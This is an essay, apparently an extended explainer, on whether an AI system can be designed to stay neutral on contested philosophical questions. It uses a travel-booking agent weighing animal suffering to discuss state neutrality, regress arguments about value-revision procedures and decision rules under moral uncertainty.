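# Can Any AI Design Stay Neutral on Contested Philosophical Questions?

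## What neutrality means and what a designer has to decide

A neutral AI system would take no side on questions about which careful people still disagree, such as which beings matter morally or what makes a life go well. Neutrality is appealing because the people who build such systems have no special authority on these questions, and a system that acts for millions of users would spread its builders' mistakes widely. Whether any design can be neutral depends first on what "neutral" means. Political philosophers have done much to clarify the term while arguing, since the 1970s, over whether a state can be neutral.

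Suppose a designer is building an agent that books travel. When a customer asks for an outing, the agent searches a list and buys the tickets. The designer does not know whether an animal's suffering counts as much as the same amount of human suffering. She has read arguments that it does, that it counts for less, and that it counts for nothing, and she wants the agent to leave the question open.

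A *commitment* is an answer to a disputed question that a design presupposes or acts on, whether or not anyone stated it. An *object-level* commitment answers a first-order question about what matters, such as "A bull's pain counts for half as much as a person's." A *meta-level* commitment is a rule for reaching or changing such answers. If the designer tells the agent to trust common intuitions over systematic moral theories, bulls will probably fare worse even though the rule doesn't mention them, since most people's intuitions favour people. The *revision procedure* is the rule by which the system changes its values or beliefs, including any rule for changing that rule. For example, the company's ethics board might vote on changes every year, and might also be able to change how it votes. *Lock-in* is a state in which a commitment has become impossible or very difficult to change. Once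 arenas, hotels and rival agents have adapted to the first agent's bookings, the weight it gives to animals may be very hard to change in practice, even if the number itself is easy to edit.

### Why saying nothing does not help

An agent whose design leaves out animals still has to make choices that depend on how much animal suffering matters. Suppose it is booking a show for a customer who would enjoy a bullfight 10 units more than a flamenco show, and the bull would suffer 30 units. Let *w* be the weight of a unit of animal suffering relative to a unit of human enjoyment or suffering. The bullfight is the better booking if 10 is greater than 30*w*, that is, if *w* is below one third. An agent that books the bullfight therefore acts like someone who puts *w* below one third, and one that books the flamenco show acts like someone who puts it above. If the agent asks the customer to choose,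 the decision depends on how the customer weighs the bull's suffering, if they consider it at all.

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as travel agents with tools for searching and buying. Each received an enthusiastic request that did not mention animal welfare. In the Seville scenario, the options were a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, and five outings that exploit no animals. Across thirteen such scenarios, an agent choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time, and no model did better. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7% of the time, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did so 19% of the time.

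A low score relative to chance reflects both disregard for animals and attention to what the customer asked for, because the researchers wrote the scenarios so that the harmful option matched the request best. The distinction hardly matters for the designer, since either way the agents mostly bought the tickets when the requests didn't mention animals. Refusing to buy anything would not have been neutral either. Brazilek and colleagues scored it as a choice for the animals, which is reasonable because the customer goes without an outing and the agent pays for no bullfight.

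None of this shows that the agents held a view about bulls. A design can include a stated answer, or it can merely behave as if that answer were true. A line in the agent's instructions saying that animal suffering counts for a tenth of human suffering is a stated answer. A program that ranks outings by how well their descriptions match the customer's words contains no claim about animals, yet it makes the bookings that someone who gave animals no weight would make. Both are commitments in the sense above, because the design acts on them. But people can find a stated answer and argue with it, whereas an answer that exists only in behaviour may go unnoticed for years and may not be stable. When Brazilek and colleagues replaced the agent's neutral company identity with that of a travel firm that cares about people, animals and places, without naming any activity to avoid, the share of harmless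 bookings rose in every model, by between 17 and 77 percentage points. Some of that rise may be ordinary obedience to instructions, as they concede, but the same model given the same request still behaved as if quite different answers were true, depending on how the firm was described.

What a model writes about animals can be uneven too. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,003 statements that discriminate against animals, more than half of them about animals raised for meat. The models had to label each statement as speciesist or not, and as morally wrong or acceptable. According to Brazilek and colleagues' summary, the models recognised speciesism but rarely condemned it.

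### Three senses of neutrality

A design has *neutrality of justification* if no disputed philosophical view serves as a reason for it. It has *neutrality of effect* if it makes no disputed view more likely to prevail than its rivals. It has *revisability* if, for each serious view, some evidence or argument would lead the system to act on that view.

A design can meet one of these criteria and fail another. The agent that matches outings to the customer's words does well on justification, because the designer's reason for it is that good matches bring fewer complaints, and people with any view of animals can accept that as a fact about the business. It does badly on effect, since it sells bullfights and makes them look like a normal thing to book. It also has no revisability, because no discovery about the minds of bulls could change the matching score. A second agent starts with *w* at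 one half, because the designer finds the case for equality about half convincing, and can move *w* to any value from zero to one as research and arguments come in. This design is revisable, but it fails on neutrality of justification because its starting point rests on a disputed view.

Neutrality of effect is hard to achieve, even by choosing a number midway between opposing views. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, gives the example of people who want different amounts of some good from the state. If one person wants −4 and another wants 6, the state can supply 1, which is equally far from both. But if a third person wants exactly 1, supplying 1 favours that person, and no amount is equally far from all three. Similarly, a weight of one half is midway between zero and one, but it favours anyone who thinks the weight should be one half.

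### The dispute over the liberal state

The distinction between neutrality of justification and neutrality of effects comes from the debate over whether a state may favour some conceptions of the good life over others. *Liberal Neutrality* (Patten, 2012) defines both. A state violates neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgment about the value of a particular conception of the good. It violates neutrality of effects when a policy makes one conception more or less successful, relative to an appropriate baseline, and no offsetting policy has the same effect on its rivals.

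John Rawls, the best-known defender of the liberal position, abandoned neutrality of effect "as impracticable", in a passage quoted by Tahzib (2019) in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*. He argued that any set of institutions influences which doctrines gain followers over time, and that it is futile to try to counteract this. The state can still justify its laws by ideas that citizens share whatever their religion or philosophy. Charles Larmore gave a moral reason for this approach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) sets out. He argues that because people can think and act on the basis of reasons, respecting them requires political principles that one can justify to them as well as to oneself, and that everyone must therefore set aside controversial views of the good.

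Will Kymlicka argued from fallibility instead. People want a life that is in fact good but may be wrong about which life that is, so they need to be able to revise their ends. A state that provides resources for only one plan of life penalises anyone who comes to doubt it. This is close to an argument for revisability. Tanchuk (2014) objects in *Justifying Bill 18* that Kymlicka's state promotes a particular kind of person, the autonomous chooser, over the wishes of parents who want to raise their children within a faith. An AI agent that anyone could in principle argue into a new view of animals is slanted in a similar way, since someone certain that God made animals for human use would consider that openness a defect.

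Joseph Raz denied that a state can be neutral, or that it should try to be. One of his examples, which Iwasa reports, is Uruguay during the war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Uruguay had no dealings with either country, but it might have been able to supply a commodity that only one of them lacked. If withholding the goods counts as hindering the country in need, then Uruguay took sides by staying out. Yet on the common understanding, Uruguay would have breached neutrality by starting to supply one army in the middle of a war. Whether it was neutral depends on the baseline, and Raz saw no rational ground for preferring one baseline to another. He also thought that many valuable parts of a culture would be less likely to survive without public support. The travel agent has the same baseline problem. Its bookings make little difference if customers would otherwise have found the bullfight themselves,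 but a good deal if they would have strolled into the nearest flamenco show.

Larmore's critics reply that respecting people is not the same as respecting whatever views they now hold. They argue that a state that favours a sound ideal and openly gives its reasons does not insult its citizens, because it appeals to their ability to reason. This seems right to defenders of persuasion, but it helps only a designer who already knows which ideal is sound, and ours does not.

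Neutral reasons can also support very partial policies. Tahzib discusses a case from Matthew Kramer in which a state makes Buddhism its official religion because it expects Buddhist teaching to make citizens peaceful and public-spirited. The policy passes the test of justification because nobody claims that Buddhism is true, yet it still privileges Buddhism. The test of effects, by contrast, rules out almost everything, so it is not much use for choosing between designs. Patten, following Kymlicka, notes that even the basic liberties have unequal effects, since dull and unpopular ways of life do worse once people are free to leave them.

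Patten's own remedy is to compare how the state treats each group rather than how well each group ends up doing. A council that opens a field to any team sport treats softball and cricket players alike, even if too few people want to play cricket to make up a game. By the same standard, the travel agent would serve the bullfight enthusiast and the vegan with equal diligence. That is a real kind of even-handedness, but it covers only customers and leaves out the bull. The debate over state neutrality mostly concerns fairness between people with conflicting views, and the bull has no view. A design that owes equal treatment only to customers has already answered part of the question.

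A policy may be neutral even when the reason for it is not. *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* reports Larmore's complaint that John Stuart Mill's principles are neutral between ways of life but rest on the disputed value of individuality. Patten accepts this kind of arrangement, since a country may stay neutral in a quarrel between two neighbours simply to keep the friendship of a third. Similarly, the designer may keep her agent open on questions about animals because she believes that moral knowledge grows through argument. That belief is a meta-level commitment that some people reject, but demanding a neutral reason for it, and then a neutral reason for that reason, starts a regress.

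### How values get into present systems

Designers don't set *w* directly when they build a language model. Its value probably comes partly from the training data. In the travel test, the models avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time and a marine park in Orlando 1% of the time, although both keep marine animals captive. Brazilek and colleagues used search interest, news and Wikipedia to measure how much of the public discussion of each activity was about its cruelty, and found a rank correlation of 0.58 with the share of harmless bookings. There were only thirteen scenarios, and the researchers could not inspect the training data. But if the training data does help explain the pattern, an agent's treatment of an animal depends partly on what people happened to write about that kind of outing.

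Next, people, or increasingly other models, compare pairs of outputs, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, published from 2016 to 2024. It reports that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, and 91% did not say which group's values they meant. The first figure is rough, since the annotators agreed only about three quarters of the time on whether a paper defined the term. Animals can't rate outputs, so their suffering counts in this process only as far as it influences the raters' choices.

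Developers also write specifications, which can be lists of principles for use in training or instructions for a particular product, like the travel firm's. People can at least inspect a written commitment, but it may still leave out the hard part. For example, the popular formula "helpful, honest and harmless" does not specify whom the system should avoid harming.

### Degrees of neutrality and four hopes

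Perhaps complete neutrality is the wrong thing to ask for. Tahzib argues that neutrality comes in degrees and has several dimensions, so a state can be more neutral in its reasons than in its effects. Revisability also comes in degrees. An agent that would need one good study to raise the weight it gives animals and a thousand to lower it can reach every view, but some much more easily than others. Tahzib offers no formula for trading the dimensions against each other and suggests looking at why neutrality matters, which seems the right advice for a designer. If she worries that she may be mistaken, revisability should count for most. If she worries that she has no right to impose her philosophy on customers, she should look harder at her reasons and at the agent's influence.

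Designers might hope to avoid settling such questions themselves in one of four main ways. The system might revise its own values, so that giving animals too much or too little weight at the start does little lasting damage. It might avoid actions that would prevent humanity from acting on either answer later. It might learn the answer from data. Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that, with enough feedback, their approach was "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" (quoted by Smart and colleagues). Or the system might leave the question to people, through instructions, votes or bargains.

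Each of these replaces the decision about the contested question itself with another decision, about how to revise, which options to count, what to learn from, or whom to ask. Robinson (2024), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes three ways for an AI system to handle moral disagreement: applying a moral theory, looking for a compromise, or treating the disagreement itself as evidence about what is right. She finds proposals of all three kinds in the literature, but little argument for choosing one over another. She suggests framing the choice in terms of moral risk. The designer of the travel agent would then have to decide how bad it would be to wrong the bulls, compared with disappointing the customers needlessly.

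## The regress argument about revision procedures

Letting the travel agent revise its own values may look like the easiest way for its designer to avoid deciding how much a bull's suffering counts. But she still has to choose how the agent makes its revisions, and people disagree about that too. The regress argument turns this difficulty into a general one:

1. A system that revises its values does so by some procedure, and its designer supplies the procedure it starts with.
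2. Different procedures can lead to different values, even on the same evidence.
3. Careful people disagree about which procedure is right.
4. If the designer uses a further procedure to choose between them, careful people will disagree about that one as well.
5. She cannot work through an endless series of procedures before she builds the system.

She therefore has to stop at a procedure that some careful people reject.

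The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines an infinite regress as a series with a first member but no last, in which each member leads to the next. A regress can count against a theory because it is objectionable in itself or because it reveals another fault. For the designer, an endless series is objectionable in itself, since she has to deliver a finite program. A philosopher who doesn't have to deliver one might worry more about another fault the regress reveals. If each procedure gets its authority only from the one above it, it is hard to see where any of them gets it.

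### What stays fixed when the system can rewrite everything

Premise 1 may seem false of a system that can change anything about itself, including its revision procedure. To see why it isn't, let the system's state be a pair (*v*, *R*), where *v* is its values and *R* is its rule for revising them. When a piece of evidence *e* arrives, the machine carries out *R*, which may change *v*, *R* or both. The interpreter, *I*, is the part of the machine that reads *R* and carries it out. The new state is then

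(*v*′, *R*′) = *I*(*v*, *R*, *e*).

Both *v* and *R* can change. *R* might contain an instruction to delete *R* and install a rule that the designer never thought of. But the designer chose the interpreter and the first pair, and these, together with the evidence and any random numbers the machine draws, determine every later pair. This is still true if the machine can replace its interpreter, because the old interpreter has to carry out the instruction to install the new one. Premise 1 is therefore about where the system's history begins, and it would hold even if no part of the original machine survived.

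During a language model's training, the learning algorithm is the closest equivalent to the interpreter. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that no known technology lets AI agents change their objectives the way people change their desires, because model updates remain subject to learning algorithms that people designed for their own purposes. If models began writing the learning algorithms for their successors, that description would be outdated, but premise 1 would still hold because people would have written the first algorithm in the series.

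A small example shows how much can depend on the first rule. Suppose the travel agent receives the same two numbers every year: the weight that people give to animal suffering in surveys, which is 0.1, and the weight that the best systematic arguments support, which is 0.9. The first step of the agent's rule sets its own weight for animal suffering, *w*, to an average of the two, with a share *k* for the arguments and the rest for the surveys, so that *w* = 0.1 + 0.8*k*. The second step changes the rule itself. It raises *k* by 0.1 if the new *w* is closer to 0.9 and lowers *k* by 0.1 if *w* is closer to 0.1, always keeping *k* between 0 and 1. The second step has some appeal because people often trust a source more when it agrees with their considered view.

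Two designers both start with *w* at 0.5 and use this rule. One sets *k* to 0.4 and the other sets it to 0.6.

| Year | *k*, first agent | *w*, first agent | *k*, second agent | *w*, second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.7 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.90 |

The bullfight is the better booking when *w* is below one third, so both agents book the flamenco show for the first two years. A designer who compared only their bookings during that time would find no difference. From the third year, the first agent books the bullfight. The designers agreed about the bull at the start, and their agents saw the same evidence. The agents' bookings diverged because one setting, in a rule that doesn't mention bulls, differed by 0.2.

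The example exaggerates, because this rule magnifies small differences. With *k* held constant, the agents would have stayed at 0.42 and 0.58 and kept booking the same show. The rule's second step is also flawed as a test of the two sources. The average always lies closer to the source with the larger share, so that source always passes, whatever the evidence. A designer who starts *k* at exactly 0.5, hoping to be even-handed, gets an agent that always gives the two sources equal weight.

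Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, describe a less artificial case. A content moderation agent has to decide whether to censor the photograph known as "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. If preserving history matters most, leaving the photograph online is the only permissible option. If the agent instead adds up the moral considerations, gives censorship 3 points and leaving the photograph online 4, and permits any option with a positive score, both options are permissible, although leaving it online is still preferable. The difference matters if the agent then chooses among permissible options partly on other grounds, such as efficiency. A platform that finds it more efficient to delete the photograph could do so under the scoring rule, but not under the rule that puts preserving history first.

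### Robinson's AI-design regress

Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, raises the problem for AI systems that make moral decisions affecting people. She starts from the view that designers should avoid arbitrary choices when people disagree about which decisions a system should make and which methods would produce them. Her earlier work on moral disagreement helps explain why. She argued there that building such a system always carries moral risk. If every design may wrong someone, a designer who picks one for no reason exposes others to that risk and cannot tell them why.

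The regress starts when the designer tries to avoid arbitrary choices. Suppose she has to choose between a compromise over bulls and a system that treats the disagreement as evidence. She could choose the one that is procedurally fairer or the one likely to come closer to the moral truth, but Robinson points out that both options can be defended on either ground. To avoid an arbitrary choice, she needs a method for deciding what fairness requires or how to get closer to the truth, and people disagree about those methods too.

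Robinson compares this with a problem for metanormativists, who hold that someone unsure which moral theory is true should decide by a higher-order rule for acting under moral uncertainty. There are several such rules, and they can conflict. Suppose the designer is 60% confident that animal suffering counts for nothing and 40% confident that it counts as much as human suffering. Under My Favourite Theory, she acts on the theory she finds most probable and books the bullfight. If she instead maximises expected choiceworthiness, she averages the strength of the reasons for each option across the theories, weighted by her confidence in each. The 0.4 × 30 = 12 expected units of suffering then outweigh the customer's extra 10 units of enjoyment, so she books the flamenco show. She still has to take sides in a dispute, now about which rule to follow, before she can book anything.

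According to Robinson, existing strategies for the metanormativists' regress recommend stopping points that are either too arbitrary for AI designers or too difficult for them to implement. Tarsney (2024), in *Metanormative Regress*, proposes stopping at the second level, with a single principle of rationality that applies even to people who reject it, and takes expected choiceworthiness as its working form. Tarsney gives reasons for stopping there, but a colleague who favours My Favourite Theory may still find the choice arbitrary. A designer could instead keep going up until the levels agree, but on the best-known proof that they will, agreement may come only after infinitely many levels, which a designer could not implement.

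Robinson proposes a new strategy for deciding where to stop. This strategy is itself a method, so premise 4 applies to it too, and someone who weighs arbitrariness against engineering difficulty differently could reasonably prefer another. But she claims only that her strategy is better than these alternatives, and a designer who can't find a method that everyone accepts can still benefit from one that is less arbitrary or easier to build. The same two standards help in choosing the travel agent's starting value of *k*. Setting it to 0.4 because that was the first number to come to mind is arbitrary. Setting it to the value that a panel of philosophers would reach after a thousand years of discussion is less arbitrary, but nobody knows how to build an agent that does this.

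### The trilemma and the tortoise

Ancient sceptics knew the general form of this problem. Around 200 CE, Sextus Empiricus recorded the argument that anyone who tries to justify a claim must give reasons without end, argue in a circle, or stop at an unsupported assumption. The travel agent's designer has the same three options. She can keep looking for higher procedures and never finish the agent, choose a procedure because that same procedure recommends it, or pick a value of *k* without justifying it.

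The designer might reply that the trilemma threatens only people who claim to have a justification, and that she just needs a working program. Willis, whose doctoral dissertation concerns the modern version of the problem, resists this kind of reply. If we need reasons for our beliefs, we may need reasons for those reasons, and giving up the word "justification" does not obviously remove the need. A customer who objects to the bullfight will want to know why the agent gives so much weight to surveys, even if the designer doesn't call her answer a justification.

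A similar regress arises for machines that repair their own faults. *A Regress Argument Concerning Autonomous Self-Correction in AI Agents* (2026) starts from the fact that such an agent has to assess its performance against a benchmark. That assessment can be wrong, as can any check on it, and no finite system can complete the whole hierarchy of checks. The agent might rely on feedback from its environment, or its designers might treat some of its capacities as basic. They could also tolerate imperfect repairs, or revise the concept of self-repair so that the problem no longer arises. All of these options have drawbacks. Environmental feedback seems the most attractive for ordinary mistakes, since an agent that buys a bullfight ticket for the wrong day will find out when the customer is turned away. But no similar event reveals the error when an agent gives bulls the wrong moral weight,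 so the regress is harder to stop for values than for skills.

Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) suggests a different reason why reasoning has to stop somewhere. A tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, from an argument in Euclid, but does not yet accept the conclusion, Z. Achilles asks it to grant a third premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise grants C but still wants to know why it should accept Z. Achilles then adds another premise, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and he is still adding premises when the dialogue ends. The usual lesson is that a reasoner cannot reach a conclusion just by adding rules of inference as premises, and at some point has to follow a rule and draw the conclusion.

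The same is true of the interpreter model. Adding a line to *R* that instructs the machine to apply *R* has no effect unless something already executes the lines of *R*. The interpreter does this, and no further line could replace it. This somewhat weakens the regress argument, because all reasoning involves relying on a rule that no written rule authorizes, so AI designers are no worse off than Achilles. But it doesn't help the designer choose between 0.4 and 0.6. Anyone who reasons must be able to draw a conclusion from premises, but reasoning doesn't require giving arguments any particular share.

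### How well the premises hold up

One might object to premise 1 that a fixed mechanism is not a philosophical stance. A processor that adds two numbers has no view about animals. People also begin with dispositions and teachers they did not choose, and we don't say that a newborn has taken a position in ethics. A reasonable test of neutrality is whether any answer to a disputed question would be a reason to choose a different mechanism. The processor is neutral by this test, because no serious moral view implies a different way of adding, but the value of *k* is not, because people who trust moral theory would set it differently from people who trust common intuition.

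The test gives a less comforting result when *R* is a paragraph of English and the interpreter is a language model. If the model is told to give people's intuitions "due weight", its training determines how much weight is due. The travel agents that Brazilek and colleagues tested booked differently once they read that the firm cared about animals, so the models did far more than arithmetic with that description. Klincewicz and Frank (2018) go further in *Making Metaethics Work for AI*, arguing that engineering an AI moral adviser will inevitably bring into its design metaethical positions, which are views about what moral claims are and whether any are true. That seems right at least for a system that revises its values. Someone who thinks there are moral facts will treat a survey as fallible evidence about them, but if there are none, a survey may be as good a place to stop as any.

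Premise 2 would matter much less if every sensible procedure eventually led to the same values. People who propose asking what humans would want after reflection hope for this kind of convergence. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) use the name "Axiom of Rational Convergence" for the underlying assumption that rational agents who keep talking under ideal conditions will converge on a single ethics. They reject it as a basis for design and treat persistent disagreement as the normal case. Persistent disagreement among actual people doesn't refute the axiom, because the axiom is about ideal conditions. But no one has shown that it is true, so a designer who relies on it has made a philosophical commitment.

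A designer who follows Leibo and colleagues also takes a side on a contested philosophical question. Their recommendations include letting communities customise their AI systems and sharing governance of those systems among many centres. In a town that loves its bullring, an AI travel agent might then give very little weight to animals' interests. Someone who thinks the question of how to treat bulls has the same right answer in every town would regard this as a mistake built into the procedure.

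Convergence can also be partial, which is easier to check. In the example, the gap between the two agents' weights is the difference in *k* multiplied by the difference between the two sources. If the surveys and the arguments both came to support 0.6, the agents would agree immediately. Even with the sources at 0.1 and 0.9, any *k* above about 0.29 favours the flamenco show in the first year, so designers who disagree widely about method can agree about that booking. Their disagreement would affect the booking only with a different customer, or in the third year of a rule that rewrites itself. A designer could look for such cases by running the system from several starting rules and comparing the bookings.

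*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) supports premise 3 by arguing that uncertainty is the rational response to disagreement about what one ought to do, and to disagreement one level up. Non-moral reasons also bear on an AI system. The travel agent's designer has to consider the customer's budget and the firm's obligations as well as the bull, and people may disagree about how these kinds of reason combine even if they agree about each one separately.

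Still, hardly anyone objects to some parts of a revision procedure, such as correcting factual errors, noticing contradictions and reading both sides of an argument before deciding. The designer can include these with little loss of neutrality. They narrow the range of acceptable procedures, but she must still decide how far to trust a common intuition when it conflicts with a well-supported theory.

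Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because a stopping point can be good even if some people reject it. Every legal system has a highest court, although a still higher court would no doubt overturn some of its rulings. The losing side can accept that appeals must end while still believing that the judges had a legal philosophy. The designer may be in a similar position if she has good reasons for her choice of *k*, explains them to customers and admits that others would have chosen differently.

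### Which kind of neutrality is left

The regress argument counts most directly against neutrality of justification, but only if the designer claims that her procedure is a good way to reach moral answers. She needs a reason for that claim, and some careful people will reject it. A designer who makes no such claim can avoid this objection by tossing a coin between 0.4 and 0.6, or by using whichever rule runs fastest on the firm's servers, because neither choice relies on a disputed philosophical view. But the choice would then be arbitrary, which Robinson wants designers to avoid, and customers would have no more reason to trust the resulting weight than one chosen by chance.

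Premise 2 is enough to undermine neutrality of effect, so the regress is hardly needed. If one value of *k* leads to bullfights and another to flamenco, each helps some view of animals to prevail, whatever the designer's reason for choosing it. The size of the effect matters more here than whether there is one, and it depends on how far the procedures diverge in practice.

A system can start from a disputed procedure and remain revisable, because it need not keep that procedure. Both agents in the example could reach any weight from zero to one if the surveys or the arguments changed enough, but neither can change its mind about method. Once *k* reaches 0, the first agent takes its weight straight from the surveys, and no argument, however good, will lead it to take arguments into account again. The designer could fix this by letting something other than agreement with the agent's own values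 move *k*, such as how often each source's conclusions had to be corrected when new facts about animals came in. The choice of that test would also be open to dispute, but enough evidence could at least bring the agent to trust the source it initially distrusted.

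## Being uncertain at every level

The designer might try to avoid choosing a stopping point by giving some credence, or degree of belief, to every procedure she takes seriously. She would do the same with the rules for choosing between procedures, the rules for choosing between those rules, and so on. No level would then contain a rule that she had simply picked. But the agent still has to book something, so it needs a way to turn this uncertainty into a decision.

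### Averages of averages

One way to combine moral theories is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, the averaging rule that favoured the flamenco show earlier. *Choiceworthiness* is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. A designer who is uncertain at every level gives some credence to this rule and some to its rivals.

Suppose the agent could warn customers, before they pay, that the bull will die. The designer finds two theories equally credible. The warning is worth 0 under the first, which gives the bull no weight, and 10 under the second. Skipping the warning is worth 3.7 under both, because it spares the customer a gloomy message. She is also torn between two rules for combining values. The even rule weights the lower and upper values equally, which here gives the expected choiceworthiness. The cautious rule gives the upper value a weight of only 0.3. The warning is therefore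 worth 5 under the even rule and 3 under the cautious rule, so only the even rule favors sending it. To settle the conflict, she applies the same two rules to the values 3 and 5, and then to the two resulting values.

| Level | Lower value | Upper value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral theories | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Rules, level 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Rules, level 2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Rules, level 3 | 3.72 | 3.80 | 0.08 |

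The gap between the two values shrinks to a fifth of its size at each level because the two weights differ by 0.2. Both values tend to 3.75 and are above 3.7 by level 3, so the agent can send the warning even though the designer never chose between the rules. If skipping the warning were worth exactly 3.75, the rules would keep disagreeing at every finite level, but the designer could still prove that the options tie in the limit.

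Trammell (2021) proved a general result of this kind, under conditions that Tarsney sets out. At each level, the designer may give credence to only finitely many theories or rules, and each must give every option a value on a numerical scale they all share. Each rule must also compromise by giving each option a value strictly between the lowest and highest values from the level below, unless those are equal. Under these conditions, the range of values for every option eventually shrinks to a single number.

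"Eventually" can mean after infinitely many levels and then some more. If the rules changed from level to level, the gap might shrink from 10 to 7.5 to 6.25 and so on, approaching 5 but never reaching it. The designer could then ask what to do given that entire series, and her uncertainty about the answer would start another one. Trammell needs further assumptions to guarantee that the gap closes along the ordinary levels 1, 2, 3 and so on. For instance, it is enough to assume that small changes in the values below produce only small changes in a rule's result and that the same rules are correct at every level. The warning example satisfies both assumptions.

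### What averaging leaves out

If the two rules are instead "take the lowest value" and "take the highest value", they give the warning values of 0 and 10. Applying them to those results gives 0 and 10 again, so the gap stays at 10 however far up the designer goes. Neither rule compromises, so the theorem doesn't apply. My Favourite Theory, which some philosophers defend, doesn't compromise either. Tarsney adds that a perfectly rational person might give some credence to infinitely many rules with no upper limit on the values they assign, which can also prevent agreement. He concludes that the theorem is important but doesn't solve the regress in general.

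A single uncompromising rule can also determine the result, even if the designer almost completely rejects it. Suppose she is 99% confident in expected choiceworthiness at every level and 1% confident in taking the lowest value. At the first level, the warning is worth 5 under expected choiceworthiness and 0 under the other rule. At the next, expected choiceworthiness gives 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, while the other rule still gives 0. After a hundred further levels, the 5 has fallen to about 1.8, and it continues towards 0. She could reasonably leave the rule out for that reason, but she would then be taking sides against people who think that one should never count on a value that a serious theory denies.

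The common scale is just as disputed. A theory that forbids paying for cruelty may not imply any particular exchange rate between cruelty and gloomy messages. If the designer doubled the values in the theory that favours the warning, making the warning worth 20, the limit would rise from 3.75 to 7.5. Tarsney recommends treating all theories as rival assignments of value on one universal scale. Uncertainty about the exchange rate then becomes uncertainty between weaker and stronger versions of the same theory. This makes the calculation coherent, but someone still has to decide how probable the stronger version is. A moral parliament, in which representatives of the theories bargain or vote, might not need a common scale, but it would need its own rules.

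Even when the values converge, the limit depends on which rules the designer included. If the cautious rule gave the upper value a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the limit would be about 1.67 and the agent would skip the warning. The designer no longer has to choose between the rules on her list, but the list still reflects her judgment about which rules are reasonable.

### Norms that bind people who reject them

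Tarsney thinks the regress should make us give up *internalism*, the view that every norm binds only people who accept it. He defines *normative externalism* as the opposing view that at least one norm binds everyone, whatever they believe.

Tarsney's argument concerns an ideal reasoner, who has unlimited time to think but no special insight into ethics. If internalism is true and she doubts a norm, she may act on it only if some higher norm permits this given her doubts. She has some doubt at every level, so she is never permitted to do anything. Tarsney rejects internalism to avoid this conclusion, which seems absurd. He also has a simpler argument. Suppose a requirement of rationality applied only to people who were at least 50% confident in it. Someone who was 47% confident that she had to send the warning could then become certain that she didn't have to, just by noticing how confident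 she was.

Externalists disagree about which norms bind in this way. Weatherson (2019), in *Normative Externalism*, argues that people should live up to the correct principles and that living up to their own is not important. On this view, in Tarsney's example, if eating factory-farmed meat is in fact permissible and slightly better for you than any other diet, you ought to eat it even if you have compelling arguments that it is seriously wrong. Similarly, a designer who gives bulls the correct weight has got the most important thing right, and if she gives them the wrong weight, spreading her credence over theories would not make up for it.

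Many people would call it reckless to book bullfights while thinking it quite likely that bullfights are seriously wrong. Weatherson (2014), in *Running risks morally*, replies that moral recklessness is not a separate wrong. People who tried to avoid it would be motivated by a concern to do whatever is right, which he finds unpleasant. Presumably they should care about the bull instead. This reply seems less persuasive for a travel agent program, since nobody needs the program to have admirable motives.

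Tarsney's main objection to Weatherson's kind of externalism uses a case from Podgorski. A person must choose between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, red and black. On one moral theory, red is worth 1 and black is worth −2, and on another the values are reversed. Each theory, taken separately, gives the gamble an expected value of −0.5, so she ought to play safe whichever theory is true. But she also knows that the theory favouring red is true exactly when red will come up, and likewise for black. The gamble is therefore certain to be worth 1, yet this externalism still requires her to take the safe option, which she knows is worse. Tarsney finds this objection almost decisive, though he notes that Robinson disagrees.

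Tarsney thinks everyone is bound by the *enkratic principle*, which requires people to respond appropriately to their beliefs about what they have reason to do. On this principle, uncertainty about bulls affects what the designer should do, but uncertainty about the principle itself does not. Expected choiceworthiness is only his working form of the principle. He leans towards a weaker version, which rules out an option only if some alternative is at least as likely to reach every level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach some level. The warning has an even chance of being worth 0 or 10, and skipping it is certain to be worth 3.7. Expected choiceworthiness requires the warning, because its expected value is 5. The weaker version permits either choice, because the warning is more likely to be worth 10 but less likely to be worth at least 3.7. Tarsney believes the two versions usually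 agree in realistic conditions, but the designer would have to accept his argument for that or choose between them.

Externalism therefore lets her answer a colleague who claims that no rule can have authority over people who reject it, but she can't use it to find out which rule has that authority. Supporters of expected choiceworthiness, of the weaker version and of equal weight for bulls can all claim that their norm binds everyone. If she installs the wrong one, externalism implies only that she has made a mistake.

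### What guidance a higher rule can give

Weatherson answers the complaint about guidance by arguing that internalists face the same problem. According to *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*' review of *Normative Externalism*, he argues that internalists must either let people follow whatever principles they hold or require them to follow the principles their evidence supports. The second option sets an external standard, because people can misjudge what their evidence supports.

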